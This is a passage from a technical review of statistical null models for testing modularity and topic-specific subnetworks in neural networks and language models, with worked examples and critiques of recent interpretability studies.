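During the real fits, the researchers estimated the quality of the dissociation every 100 epochs and kept the best version from 2,000 epochs. They do not say whether they selected the shuffled refits the same way. If they did not, the real fits had about 20 more chances to score well. This is unlikely to explain the difference between 0.261 and 0.010, but a fair control should use the same selection.

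Shuffling the targets also removes all information about both tasks. This control shows that the method cannot create a dissociation from noise, but the method might still separate two tasks that share the same mechanism. A further experiment tested this in networks trained on 11 tasks. For two unrelated tasks, the highest index for an invertible map was 0.704 in networks with softplus activations and 0.472 in networks with tanh activations. For pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay, the index never exceeded 0.052.

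In the tanh networks, choosing individual neurons gave an index of 0.00 for the unrelated tasks, while a rotation, which does not stretch the space, gave 0.37. The evidence for modules that are not groups of neurons therefore does not depend entirely on stretching.

### Retrieval in vision and language models

For transformers, Saha and colleagues used retrieval instead of ablation. In the vision transformer Swin-B, they learned one subspace for an image's content and another for its artistic style, then looked up each image's nearest neighbours in both. With an invertible map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. When they shuffled the content and style labels before learning the map, both ratios were close to 1.

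They also tried to separate two properties that cannot be separated. Using handwritten digits in 100 styles, they learned one subspace for the exact content of an image and one for the digit it showed. The exact content determines the digit, so the method should fail, and it did. The same procedure did separate content from style in these images.

This shows that the method does not always produce a positive result, but a logically impossible task is an easy test. The method failed in a more natural setting on ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, where neither ratio exceeded 1.3 for an invertible map with the same labels and procedure. The ResNets may mix content with style, or represent too little style for any map to isolate.

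The researchers looked for separate subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models. When they used an invertible map in GPT-2 XL, searches in the semantic subspace returned sentences with matching grammar 95% less often than searches in the syntactic subspace did. Searches in the syntactic subspace returned paraphrases 79% less often than those in the semantic one. Groups of neurons showed no such difference.

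These results show where the information is but not whether the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, yet ablating it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

None of the controls in the paper's appendix uses an untrained network, and the random-label control covers only Swin-B. Both gaps matter for the language results. The researchers acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, and their example sentences with matching grammar share words such as "through", "their" and "when". They average activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so even an untrained transformer would produce similar vectors for sentences that share words.

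Testing an untrained GPT-2 XL would show how much of the retrieval result comes from this. To test for a causal module, researchers would also have to remove the syntactic subspace from the trained model while it runs and check whether performance drops more on grammar than on meaning. As controls, they would remove random subspaces with the same variance and subspaces refitted to shuffled sentence pairs.

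## Choosing a null model for transformer activations

Besides having most of their variance along a few directions, transformer activations have several other properties that break simple null models.

### Coordinates with very large values

In most transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values far outside the normal range. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these massive activations as hundreds or thousands of times the typical value, concentrated at one token position and largely the same for every input.

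Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, looked for massive activations in 24 open models by running each on the same 5,000 texts. They counted a value as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector. By their count, 20 models had such values, although the values they report for two of these do not meet the second condition. The largest value was 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B (against a median of 31.2) and 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b (against 5.94), but only 956 in Qwen3.5-9B, which did not qualify. In 22 of the 24 models the largest value was in the residual stream, so outliers are a bigger problem for claims about residual-stream coordinates and directions than for claims about MLP neurons.

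Changing the architecture may not remove outlier activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 million and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the outlier formed again inside that channel.

Some coordinates are also large on ordinary tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five of these "rogue dimensions" dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Similarities between tokens computed without that coordinate explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original similarities. Grouping texts by cosine similarity in this layer would therefore mostly mean grouping them by one coordinate out of 768. Setting that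 coordinate to zero hardly changed XLNet's predictions, so the groups might have little to do with how the network works.

### How one coordinate hides or creates a topic

Suppose a researcher has two biology prompts and two law prompts, and each activation vector has three coordinates. The first is large and depends on punctuation. The other two depend on the topic:

- biology: (90, 1, 0) and (110, 1, 0)
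- law: (90, 0, 1) and (110, 0, 1)

She can compare the raw vectors or adjust them first. Centring subtracts each coordinate's average over all four prompts. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Ranking replaces the numbers within each vector by their order, so (90, 1, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1), and she then correlates the ranks. The similarities are:

| Adjustment | Two biology prompts | Biology and law, same punctuation | Biology and law, different punctuation |
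|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Centring | −0.99 | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| Standardising | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Ranking | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without adjustment, the large coordinate almost completely hides the topics. Centring makes this worse because it removes the coordinate's large average but leaves its variation, so the prompts pair up by punctuation. After either standardising or ranking, the biology prompts are more similar to each other than to the law prompts.

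The same coordinate can create a difference between topics. If both biology prompts have 90 in the first coordinate, both law prompts have 110, and the other two coordinates are unrelated to topic, centring gives a similarity of 0.99 within each topic and −0.99 or lower between topics. Standardising removes the gap in this case, and the average similarity is −0.33 both within and between topics.

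Timkey and van Schijndel tested these adjustments by checking how well the similarity of word vectors agreed with human judgments. Standardising worked best. Centring helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary widely. Ranking helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

Standardising has the drawback of giving a nearly constant coordinate as much weight as one that varies widely. The researcher also has to apply the same adjustment to the real data and to every null data set. A label shuffle stays valid without any adjustment, but its result may then depend on a single coordinate.

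### Shared directions and the first token

Vectors can also resemble each other because they share a component spread over many coordinates. If each vector is the sum of a common part of length m and an unrelated part of length s, the expected cosine similarity of two unrelated texts is roughly

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2},$$

which is 0.9 when m is three times s. A similarity of 0.95 between two biology texts would then be only slightly above the baseline. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, random pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 in two older models that give each word a single fixed vector.

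Centring removes the constant part that all activations share, but leaves any direction along which all the texts vary. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there. If one of these components tracks formality, for example, any two topics that differ in formality will look like separate clusters.

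The first token needs separate treatment. With causal attention, it receives no information from later tokens, so if every prompt starts with the same marker, the marker's vector is identical across prompts and contains no information about the topic. Massive activations also usually occur at this token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them mainly to the MLPs, which raise the affected token's activations to hundreds or thousands of times the magnitude of other tokens' activations.

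Averaging activations over a prompt can make the first token's massive activation look like an effect of topic. Suppose the first token has a value of 10,000 in one coordinate and every other token has a value near zero. The average is then 100 for a 100-token prompt and 25 for a 400-token prompt, so if the recipes are shorter than the legal texts, the coordinate will seem to respond to recipes. Leaving the first token out of the average solves the problem, as long as no other token has a massive activation.

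### Dependence between tokens and layers

Even a weak resemblance between the tokens of one text greatly reduces the amount of evidence they provide. If any two of a text's n tokens have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With 500 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10, which is why treating tokens as independent overstates the evidence so badly.

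Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with successive moments of a recording. As *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains, shuffling time points preserves the correlations between neurons but destroys the smoothness of their activity over time, and shuffling conditions does the opposite. Shuffling token positions in a transformer's activations would likewise preserve the correlations between neurons but destroy the order of the text.

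Successive layers are not independent either, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If a layer's contribution is uncorrelated with the existing vector and has a tenth of its variance, the coordinates before and after that layer have a correlation of about 0.95. A topic direction that appears in ten layers in a row may therefore be one finding repeated ten times. To test what one layer contributes, the researcher can analyse the vectors that layer adds instead of the running total, and compare them with the vectors added by untrained layers.

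### Rotating the activations at random

A random rotation tests whether a module consists of neurons or only of directions. The researcher records the activations of d neurons on n prompts as a table H with n rows and d columns. She draws a random orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space without stretching it, and computes

$$H' = HR.$$

Each column of H′ is now a random mixture of all the neurons. She repeats the whole analysis, including any selection, on these columns as if they were neurons, and then draws another rotation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotation among its null models and notes that the method needs no retraining and at most one forward pass.

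A rotation preserves every distance and cosine similarity between prompts. An ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation, so it can predict the topic equally well from H and H′. Statistics that depend only on these properties have the same value in every rotated copy, so this null model cannot test them. It is suitable for statistics that treat the columns separately, such as the selectivity of the best neuron.

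Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ten of them are higher by 1 on average for biology, and the rest do not respond to the topic. The difference between topics is then a vector of length √10. A random rotation spreads this vector over all 1,000 columns, so a typical column differs by √(10/1,000) = 0.1 and the largest usually differs by about 0.34, well below the difference of 1 in the ten biology neurons. If all 1,000 neurons had instead differed by 0.1, the vector would have the same length and a probe would do equally well, but no neuron would stand out from the rotated columns.

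Rejecting the null model is more surprising in some parts of a transformer than in others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that an MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special directions and may encourage features to line up with them, though features often don't. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate everything the network writes to it, undo the rotation wherever the network reads from it, and get the same outputs.

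Experiments on image classifiers support the claim about neurons. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) rotated the inputs to the nonlinear functions in a trained network's first layers, froze those layers and retrained the rest. Even after retraining, the error was higher than the original network's by about as much as if the first layers had never been trained. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of one architecture trained from different random starts. Their individual neurons matched more closely before a random rotation than after it.

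*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared versions of Pythia-70m trained from different random starts. It applied one version's sparse autoencoder to the residual streams of the others and correlated the strength of each feature between versions. At most 8% of features had a correlation above 0.5 in any layer. After a rotation to align the two models, 15% to 51% did, depending on the layer. This suggests that the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so a claim that particular coordinates form a module needs a comparison with rotated coordinates more than most claims do. For example, the language units of AlKhamissi and colleagues are coordinates of the residual stream. One could test them by ablating an equal number of rotated coordinates, chosen with the same localizer.

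A network can pass the rotation test without having learned any topic. In a random ReLU layer, many neurons fire on one of two inputs and output exactly zero on the other, whereas the values in a rotated column are almost never exactly zero. Any count of neurons active on only one topic will therefore be higher for the original activations than for the rotated ones, even before training. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes this sort of alignment between activations and neurons to the activation function. With functions that favour other directions, the activations clustered around those directions instead. Researchers should therefore run the rotation test on untrained networks too.

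Outliers also make the real coordinates look specialised compared with the rotated ones. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 999 have 1, rotation spreads the large coordinate over all the columns and raises a typical column's standard deviation to about 2.4. Topic differences measured in standard deviations then shrink in most of the rotated columns. Standardising before rotating prevents this.

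Failing the test does not rule out modules that are subspaces, such as those Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks. Only 30% of the units in those networks were specialised for one of two unrelated tasks, compared with 74% in networks that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In the softplus networks, ablating groups of neurons gave a dissociation index of 0.59, not far below the 0.73 for the best rotation.

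### Surrogates that keep means and covariances

Neurons may also seem to form groups simply because they are correlated and some are more active than others. Elsayed and Cunningham developed a null model for this problem in 2017. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* explains that researchers need such a model because they can find many kinds of pattern by chance in a large recording, and must check whether a pattern goes beyond simpler features of the data. Elsayed and Cunningham's method generates surrogate data that share those features but have no further structure.

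For a transformer, the data would form a block of numbers Z with one entry for each token position t, neuron k and prompt c. After subtracting the means, the covariance between neurons i and j is

$$\Sigma^{K}_{ij} = \sum_{t}\sum_{c} Z_{tic}\,Z_{tjc}.$$

The researcher computes the covariances between positions and between prompts in the same way. Among the distributions whose expected means and covariances match the real ones, she then picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least additional structure, and draws surrogates from it. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three versions of the surrogates, which preserve the covariances across time only, across time and neurons, or across time, neurons and stimuli. Comparing the three indicates which covariances account for a result.

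If she has only one vector per document, and treats the documents as independent, the surrogate is simply a multivariate normal distribution. She finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the neurons, and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \mu + Lz$$

for each surrogate document, where μ is the mean vector and z contains independent standard normal numbers.

These surrogates can test whether a group of neurons acts together more than its pairwise correlations imply. They have the same correlations as the data on average, so they cannot test whether neurons are correlated, and modularity Q computed from the correlations will be about the same for both.

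For example, suppose ten neurons each output +1 or −1. On half of the prompts they all take the same value, decided by one coin toss, and on the other half each neuron tosses its own coin. Every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that all ten output +1 on a given prompt is about 25%. In normal surrogates with the same means and correlations, all ten are above zero on only 1/11 of prompts, or 9%. (If the neurons were independent, the figure would be 0.1%.)

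The gap between 25% and 9% exaggerates the group effect because normal surrogates have no on and off states. A better surrogate draws normal numbers with a correlation of 0.71 and keeps only their signs, producing values of +1 and −1 with a correlation of 0.5. All ten neurons are then on for about 18% of prompts. On 1,000 independent prompts, the real group would still be about six standard deviations above this, but more than 40% of the apparent excess disappears. MLP activations are also far from normal, with many small values and a few large ones, so surrogates should reproduce each neuron's distribution as well as the correlations.

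The number of neurons also affects the result. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* used 1,000 surrogate data sets to test whether the activity of a population of neurons rotated through a regular cycle. The result was significant with all the recorded neurons but not with a smaller sample. A non-significant result for a group of 20 neurons may therefore be due to the group's small size.

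### Null models that remove the module

A null model that preserves too many properties will also preserve the claimed structure. For instance, if biology prompts form a cluster, their activations will covary. Surrogates that keep the covariances between prompts will contain the same cluster, so the real cluster will not look unusual by comparison.

Adjusting the activations can have the same effect. One common method for removing rogue dimensions subtracts the mean and deletes the top principal components, about one for every 100 dimensions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with a standard deviation of 1, and 200 of them rise by 2 on the half of the prompts that concern biology. The variance along their shared direction is about 201, compared with 1 in every other direction. That direction is the top principal component, so deleting it removes the biology module. Standardising within each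 topic would also remove the module, because it sets every topic's mean to zero.

Ablation can miss a module for a different reason, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a network of two internal nodes. Each node copies the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Ablating one node changes nothing because the other is sufficient. But if the researcher forces one node on while the input is off, the output switches on. Finding no damage after ablation therefore does not prove that a group has no function, so activating the group is also a useful test.

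A positive control can reveal whether a null model is too strict. The researcher runs the same procedure on a module that other evidence already supports, such as the neurons for Chinese or computer code that Armstrong and colleagues found. If those modules also fail the test, a failure on biology is only weak evidence against a biology module. The researcher can also add an artificial effect to the recorded activations, for example by raising those of 100 chosen neurons by half a standard deviation on biology inputs, and count how often the test detects it.

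### Matching the null model to the claim

A very simple null model for groups of neurons, included in the table below, shuffles each neuron's activations across documents independently of the other neurons. Real neurons almost always score higher than this baseline because their activations are nearly always correlated.

| Claim | Null model | Preserves | Destroys | What rejection shows | How it misleads |
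|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units are selective for a topic | Shuffled labels | The network and all activations | The link between activation and label | Activations contain information about the label | Words, format or source can differ between topics |
| The selective units are neurons, not just directions | Random rotation | Distances between prompts and all linear information | Alignment with neurons | Single neurons carry more of the topic than random directions do | Outliers or the activation function can cause the alignment |
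| Units are active together | Each neuron shuffled separately | The distribution of each neuron | All correlations | Some neurons are correlated | Any shared influence is enough, even without groups |
| Groups act together beyond pairwise correlation | Covariance-preserving surrogates | Means and covariances | Higher-order structure | The group has joint activity that the correlations do not imply | Surrogates with the wrong distributions are too easy to beat |
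| Training produced the specialisation | Re-randomised weights | Architecture, prompts, and size of the weights | The learned arrangement of the weights | Training raised the statistic | Any kind of learning may have raised it |
| A topic depends on its own units | Ablation of matched random groups | The network, prompts, and group size and activity | Membership of the claimed module | These units matter more to the topic than similar units do | They may matter equally to other topics, or a backup may hide their role |

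A claim of a topic-specialised subnetwork usually combines several of these rows, so it needs several null models. The order of the tests matters little for the statistics, but tests that need only recorded activations take much less compute than ablation.

### A test of a biology subnetwork

Suppose a researcher claims that a model the size of Mistral-7B has learned a biology subnetwork of 459 neurons, or 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. Before looking at any activations, she writes down the following design.

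For prompts, she collects 120 documents each on biology, chemistry, history and law, half from an encyclopedia and half from textbooks. She cuts them to 200 tokens, checks that the model predicts the text about equally well in all four subjects, and leaves out the first token. She then averages each neuron's activation over each document and shuffles by document.

**Selection.** She computes three t-values for every neuron, comparing biology with each of the other subjects, using half of the documents in each subject and source. She ranks the neurons by the lowest of the three and takes the top 459. She uses the lowest because a neuron that responds to science in general would have a high t-value for biology against law but not against chemistry.

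**Held-out test.** She standardises each neuron using the selection documents, then scores each held-out document by averaging its 459 standardised activations. She compares biology with each other subject, shuffling the two labels 9,999 times within each source. All three comparisons must give p < 0.05. She doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because she can't pick the best of the three. With 60 documents per subject, each comparison has about an 86% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

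**Untrained networks.** She re-randomises the weights and embeddings 99 times, keeping their means and variances, and repeats the selection and scoring in each network. Her statistic is the smallest of the three differences between biology and another subject, measured in standard deviations of the document scores. With 99 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The networks have to process fewer than ten million tokens in total.

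She does the same with 99 random rotations of the trained activations in each layer. Since averaging and rotation are linear, she can rotate the document averages instead of every token. If the rotated columns do as well as the neurons, she has to give up the claim that the subnetwork consists of neurons.

As control prompts, she writes 60 texts that use biological words in other senses, such as prison cells, power plants, church organs and family trees. Biology documents must score higher than these texts by at least half of the smallest difference found in the held-out test.

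**Ablation.** She replaces the activations of the 459 neurons with their averages over general text, then measures accuracy on 400 new exam questions in each subject. She predicts that accuracy on biology will fall by at least 10 percentage points more than on any other subject. The controls are 199 random groups of neurons that match the 459 in number per layer and have similar variability. She also selects 459 neurons for history by the same method, and expects the reverse result when she ablates them.

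**Positive control.** She runs the design on Chinese, English, Spanish and code, looking for a Chinese subnetwork.

Suppose that the positive control succeeds and that, on held-out documents, biology scores 1.2 standard deviations above the closest subject, with p = 0.0001. None of the untrained networks exceeds 0.7, none of the rotations exceeds 0.4, and the texts about prison cells and power plants score little higher than history does. These results support the claim that the model learned neurons selective for biology.

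But ablating them lowers accuracy by 9 points on biology, 8 on chemistry, and 7 each on history and law. Ablating the matched random groups lowers accuracy by about 8 points on every subject, and a third of those groups show at least as large a gap between biology and the next subject. If ablation changes whether the model gets a question right on about 15% of questions, the 1-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the result excludes the 10-point gap she predicted.

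This outcome refutes the claim that biology depends on its own subnetwork, unless other neurons can take over when these are missing. To check that possibility, she sets the 459 neurons to their average values on biology while the model reads neutral text. If this shifts the model's predictions towards biology no more than doing the same to matched random groups does, she should withdraw the claim and report only that the neurons are selective.

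## How published modularity claims have fared

Kriegeskorte and colleagues surveyed brain-imaging papers, but there seems to be no equivalent systematic audit of the baselines in interpretability papers. Nobody knows, therefore, what share of modularity claims would hold up against a suitable null model. But we can apply the same rule to each of a set of studies and see which claims pass.

For each study, the rule records:

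- what the researchers claimed, or which claim they tested
- which null model they ran
- by how much the statistic exceeded it
- which relevant null model they did not run

Studies use different statistics, so the rule compares them by the share of the effect that is left after subtracting the null model:

$$\text{share left} = \frac{\text{observed value} - \text{value under the null model}}{\text{observed value} - \text{value with no effect}}.$$

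This section classifies each claim by how much of its effect remains after subtracting the null model's result. For example, 33.8% of T5's experts counted as functional for word senses, but so did 25.2% of random groups, which leaves 8.6 percentage points, or 25% of the effect. A claim survived if at least half of the effect remains (an arbitrary cutoff), and shrank if less than half remains but the difference from the null model is still clear. It failed if there is no clear difference, and was never tested if no null model addressed it.

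Four recent studies need a closer look before they can go in the table, because their baselines are easy to misread.

### Clusters imposed by training

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked whether a network with separate clusters of weights also has separate functions. They divide the inputs of a weight matrix W into k groups, divide its outputs into k groups, and pair them up. Their clusterability score is the share of the squared weights that lies within the pairs:

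$$C = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{k}\sum_{i \in U_r,\, j \in V_r} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2},$$

where U_r and V_r are the r-th groups of inputs and outputs. They compare C with 1/k, which they treat as the score of random clusters. For Pythia-70m, the scores were:

| Groups (k) | 1/k | Ordinary model | After training for clusterability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
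| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that ordinary models have highly enmeshed clusters, but the comparison with 1/k is weak evidence for this. Across all ways of pairing the input groups with the output groups, the average C is exactly 1/k for any matrix, however modular, because each block of weights falls within a pair in one out of every k pairings. The best pairing must therefore score at least 1/k. Three of the five scores are lower, so they cannot come from the best pairing. The published algorithm clusters the inputs and outputs separately and has no step for matching the results, so even a perfectly modular matrix could score zero.

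The score of 0.601 for two groups is also hard to interpret, because the groups can differ in size. In a matrix with no structure, pairing 72% of the inputs with 72% of the outputs, and the remaining inputs with the remaining outputs, gives an expected score of 0.60. Clustering shuffled copies of the weights, as Filan and colleagues did, would have given a fairer baseline for every k.

In the more important experiment, which does not depend on these scores, the researchers trained networks with an extra loss term that rewards clusterability, usually with four arbitrary groups of equal size. They then tested each group by switching it off, and by switching off all the others. In a small classifier of CIFAR-10 images, one group could recognise trucks on its own, and removing it ruined performance on trucks.

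Groups of neurons specialised in classes in ordinary networks as well as in clustered ones, where one group looked like a truck module. This is unsurprising because each group contains 16 of the layer's 64 neurons, and removing any quarter of the layer will probably hurt some classes more than others. Neither the clustered nor the ordinary version of Gemma trained on chemistry questions showed much specialisation. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their clustered models are no more specialised than ordinary ones, though they allow that there might be specialisation at another level of detail.

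The clustered network did have one benefit, which was smaller circuits for each class. The circuits left after removing every connection that a class didn't need had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in the clustered one. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen connections, instead of those between clusters, would test whether the clusters are responsible.

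### Modules that compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tried to produce specialisation by controlling which neurons the network uses. Their main network was an image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons after its convolutional layers. They divided one of these layers into modules and silenced all but the most active module for each image. Two extra training terms rewarded a confident choice of module for each image and equal use of the modules across images. These terms did not use the class labels, although the ordinary classification loss still did.

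The measure of specialisation was the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module, which is zero if the two are unrelated and at most ln 4, or about 1.39, with four modules. On 100 ImageNet classes, with four modules in the second hidden layer, it averaged 0.649, compared with 0.036 for equivalent blocks in an ordinary network and 0.049 in a network trained with the method of Golechha and colleagues. All three networks classified about 58% of images correctly.

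The ordinary network is a good baseline because its blocks are arbitrary groups of neurons. Shuffling the labels would also show the score expected by chance, which is above zero because the number of images is finite. With 100 classes, four equally used modules and 5,000 images, that score is about (99 × 3)/(2 × 5,000) = 0.03. Chance could therefore explain most of a score like 0.036 but very little of 0.649.

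The high score doesn't show whether the specialisation comes from learning the classes or from visual similarity. The extra terms reward the network for sorting images into clear groups, and pictures of dogs resemble each other whether or not the network has learned to classify them. Training with the extra terms but no classification loss would show how much class information comes from visual similarity.

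The researchers did use a permutation test for another claim, that larger sets of modules subdivide the classes of smaller ones. They trained separate networks with 4, 8 and 16 modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module when there were four, 28.3% also shared one when there were eight, compared with 13.9% when the class assignments were permuted. If every module had split evenly in two, the figure would have been 48%, so the result is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect subdivision. The result for 8 to 16 modules is about halfway.

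They also report that 69% of the classes in a typical smaller module came from the same larger module. This is less informative than it sounds, because the network with clustered weights scored 66% on the same measure even though its pairs of classes stayed together no more often than chance.

For a causal test, they assigned each class to the module that its images used most, then ablated the modules one at a time. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

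| Network | Hidden layer | Classes assigned to the module | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the gap is almost the same in both networks. This is probably because the researchers assigned each class to its most active block, so removing that block takes away more of the layer's activity for that class than for others. Competition still made the damage relatively more specific. The assigned classes lost twice as much accuracy as the others, compared with 1.5 times as much in the ordinary network. The third layer gives much better evidence, with a ratio of about 3, against 1.5 in the ordinary network. The paper presents the gaps as evidence of causal specialisation, but its discussion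 compares them only with the clustered network, not the ordinary one.

The selectivity result also extended to a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, where mutual information rose from 0.074 to 1.117 in one layer.

### Experts chosen by a router

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Switch Transformer, a small learned component called a router chooses which experts process each input or token. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a version of their classifier with a learned router. The mutual information between class and expert was 0.50 with four experts, 0.78 with eight and 0.90 with 16. Learned routing therefore produced clear class preferences, but accuracy fell from 57.6% to 51.0% as the number of experts rose.

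A router with fixed random weights would be an important baseline for these results. A random router tends to send similar images to the same expert, so the experts could have class preferences even if the router had learned nothing.

The same language model can provide evidence both for and against modularity. Switch Transformer had far more functional experts for language tasks than random groups did, but it could largely work without them after fine-tuning. Both results are about language tasks, not subjects such as law or biology.

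The main alternative explanation for apparent specialization by subject is vocabulary. The router receives token vectors, so it may send most occurrences of "court" to one expert whatever the context, and that expert will process more legal text as a result. Suppose an expert handles 20% of the tokens in legal texts and 12% of those in an equally large set of recipes. A null model that shuffles the expert assignments among all tokens would give about 16% for both, so almost any router would show a larger difference between subjects than this null model does.

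A stricter null model shuffles expert assignments only among occurrences of the same token. This preserves how often each token goes to each expert but removes the effect of context. If the expert still handled 19% of legal tokens and 13% of recipe tokens after this shuffle, vocabulary would explain 6 of the 8 percentage points. Only the other 2 could be evidence that the router distinguishes the topics by more than their words. To test whether those 2 points are significant, the researcher would still have to treat documents, not tokens, as the independent units.

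### Subnetworks trained with a sparsity penalty

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, looked for modules among individual weights. Their main network has three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It takes two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and outputs the last seven binary digits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate output neurons for each. An L1 penalty during training pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.

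They extracted a subnetwork for each calculation as follows:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the output for the calculation changes.
2. Repeat this for each of the network's 194,700 weights.
3. In each weight matrix, keep the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect is practically zero.
4. Set all other weights to zero and test the network on all five calculations.

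Across 30 training runs, the subnetworks largely preserved accuracy on their own calculations and did worse on the others. The same pattern appeared with logic problems, pairs of handwritten digits, and a two-block transformer.

However, the method would produce the worse performance on other calculations in any network, modular or not. Changing a weight that leads to the output for a² cannot affect the output for a + b, so the subnetwork for a + b loses all the output weights for a². Its output for a² then depends only on the bias terms and is the same for every input.

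The accuracy that remains after masking is also misleading. Always answering zero gets 50% of the digits of a + b right on average, and 69% of the digits of a², because squares have many predictable zeros. The differences in remaining accuracy that Shi and colleagues attribute to overlap between the calculations may therefore only reflect how easy the digits are to guess. A better test would mask only the hidden layers, keep every output weight, and compare the result with that of random masks of the same size.

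For the hidden layers, the researchers computed a score, M, which is 0 if every selected weight matters equally to all five calculations and 1 if each matters to only one. In the last of the three hidden-layer matrices, the median M was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a strong one. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, gave lower scores in the deeper layers, so the effect seems to depend on sparsity.

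But M also depends on how many weights are selected. Suppose each calculation selects weights at random and all selected weights matter equally. If each list contains a fraction p of the weights, the expected score is approximately

$$M = \frac{1-(1-p)^5-p}{4p}.$$

This is 0.51 when each list contains a quarter of the weights, and 0.97 when each contains 1.1%, because short lists rarely overlap. The sparsity penalty shortens the lists by leaving fewer weights with a measurable effect. The smallest subnetwork for a(a + b) kept about 1.1% of all weights. Shorter lists could therefore explain much of the rise in M. Shuffling each calculation's importance scores among the weights of a matrix and recomputing M would show how much of the rise they explain.

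The score without a penalty, 0.277, is well below 0.51. The calculations in that network share important weights much more than random lists would.

The researchers also combined subnetworks to compute a(a + b), passing a and the output of the a + b subnetwork to the multiplication subnetwork. With stronger penalties, this worked at least as well as computing it directly with the full network. This shows that the subnetworks do useful calculations, but the full network also outputs sums and products, and the experiment lacked a baseline that ran the full network twice in the same way. If that baseline worked equally well, the experiment would be no evidence of modularity.

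### Modules for coding, mathematics and writing in Qwen2.5

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for modules in three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They illustrated the modules beside the lobes of the human brain but didn't measure any resemblance between the two.

The researchers recorded each neuron's average activation on each text and standardised each neuron's values. Their algorithm divides the neurons and the texts into the same number of groups and pairs each neuron group with a text group. It then moves neurons and texts between groups in turn to find pairs with high average activation, while avoiding very small groups. With ten modules in the largest model, the average activation within pairs was 0.70.

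The method scored higher than five other clustering algorithms on the combination of activation and balance, but it is the only one of the six that directly maximises that combination. With 20 modules in the largest model, a logistic regression on the modules' average activations assigned texts to one of seven categories, such as coding, mathematics or translation, with 82% accuracy. Using modules from the best of the other algorithms, it reached 80%.

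These comparisons suggest that the new algorithm finds somewhat better groups than the alternatives, but they aren't evidence that the model has distinct groups. The modules are also "decoupled" partly by definition, because the algorithm allows each neuron to belong to only one.

Even the ring of neurons from the earlier discussion of graphs, which has no distinct groups, can match the average activation found in Qwen2.5. Suppose the two shared inputs, x and y, are normally distributed and account for a third of each neuron's variance, and the rest is independent noise. If we cut the ring into ten equal arcs and match each text to the arc that it activates most, the average activation within pairs is about

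$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}} \times 1.21 \approx 0.70,$$

the same as for the ten modules in the largest model. Qwen2.5 may well have more distinct groups than the ring, but this number cannot show it.

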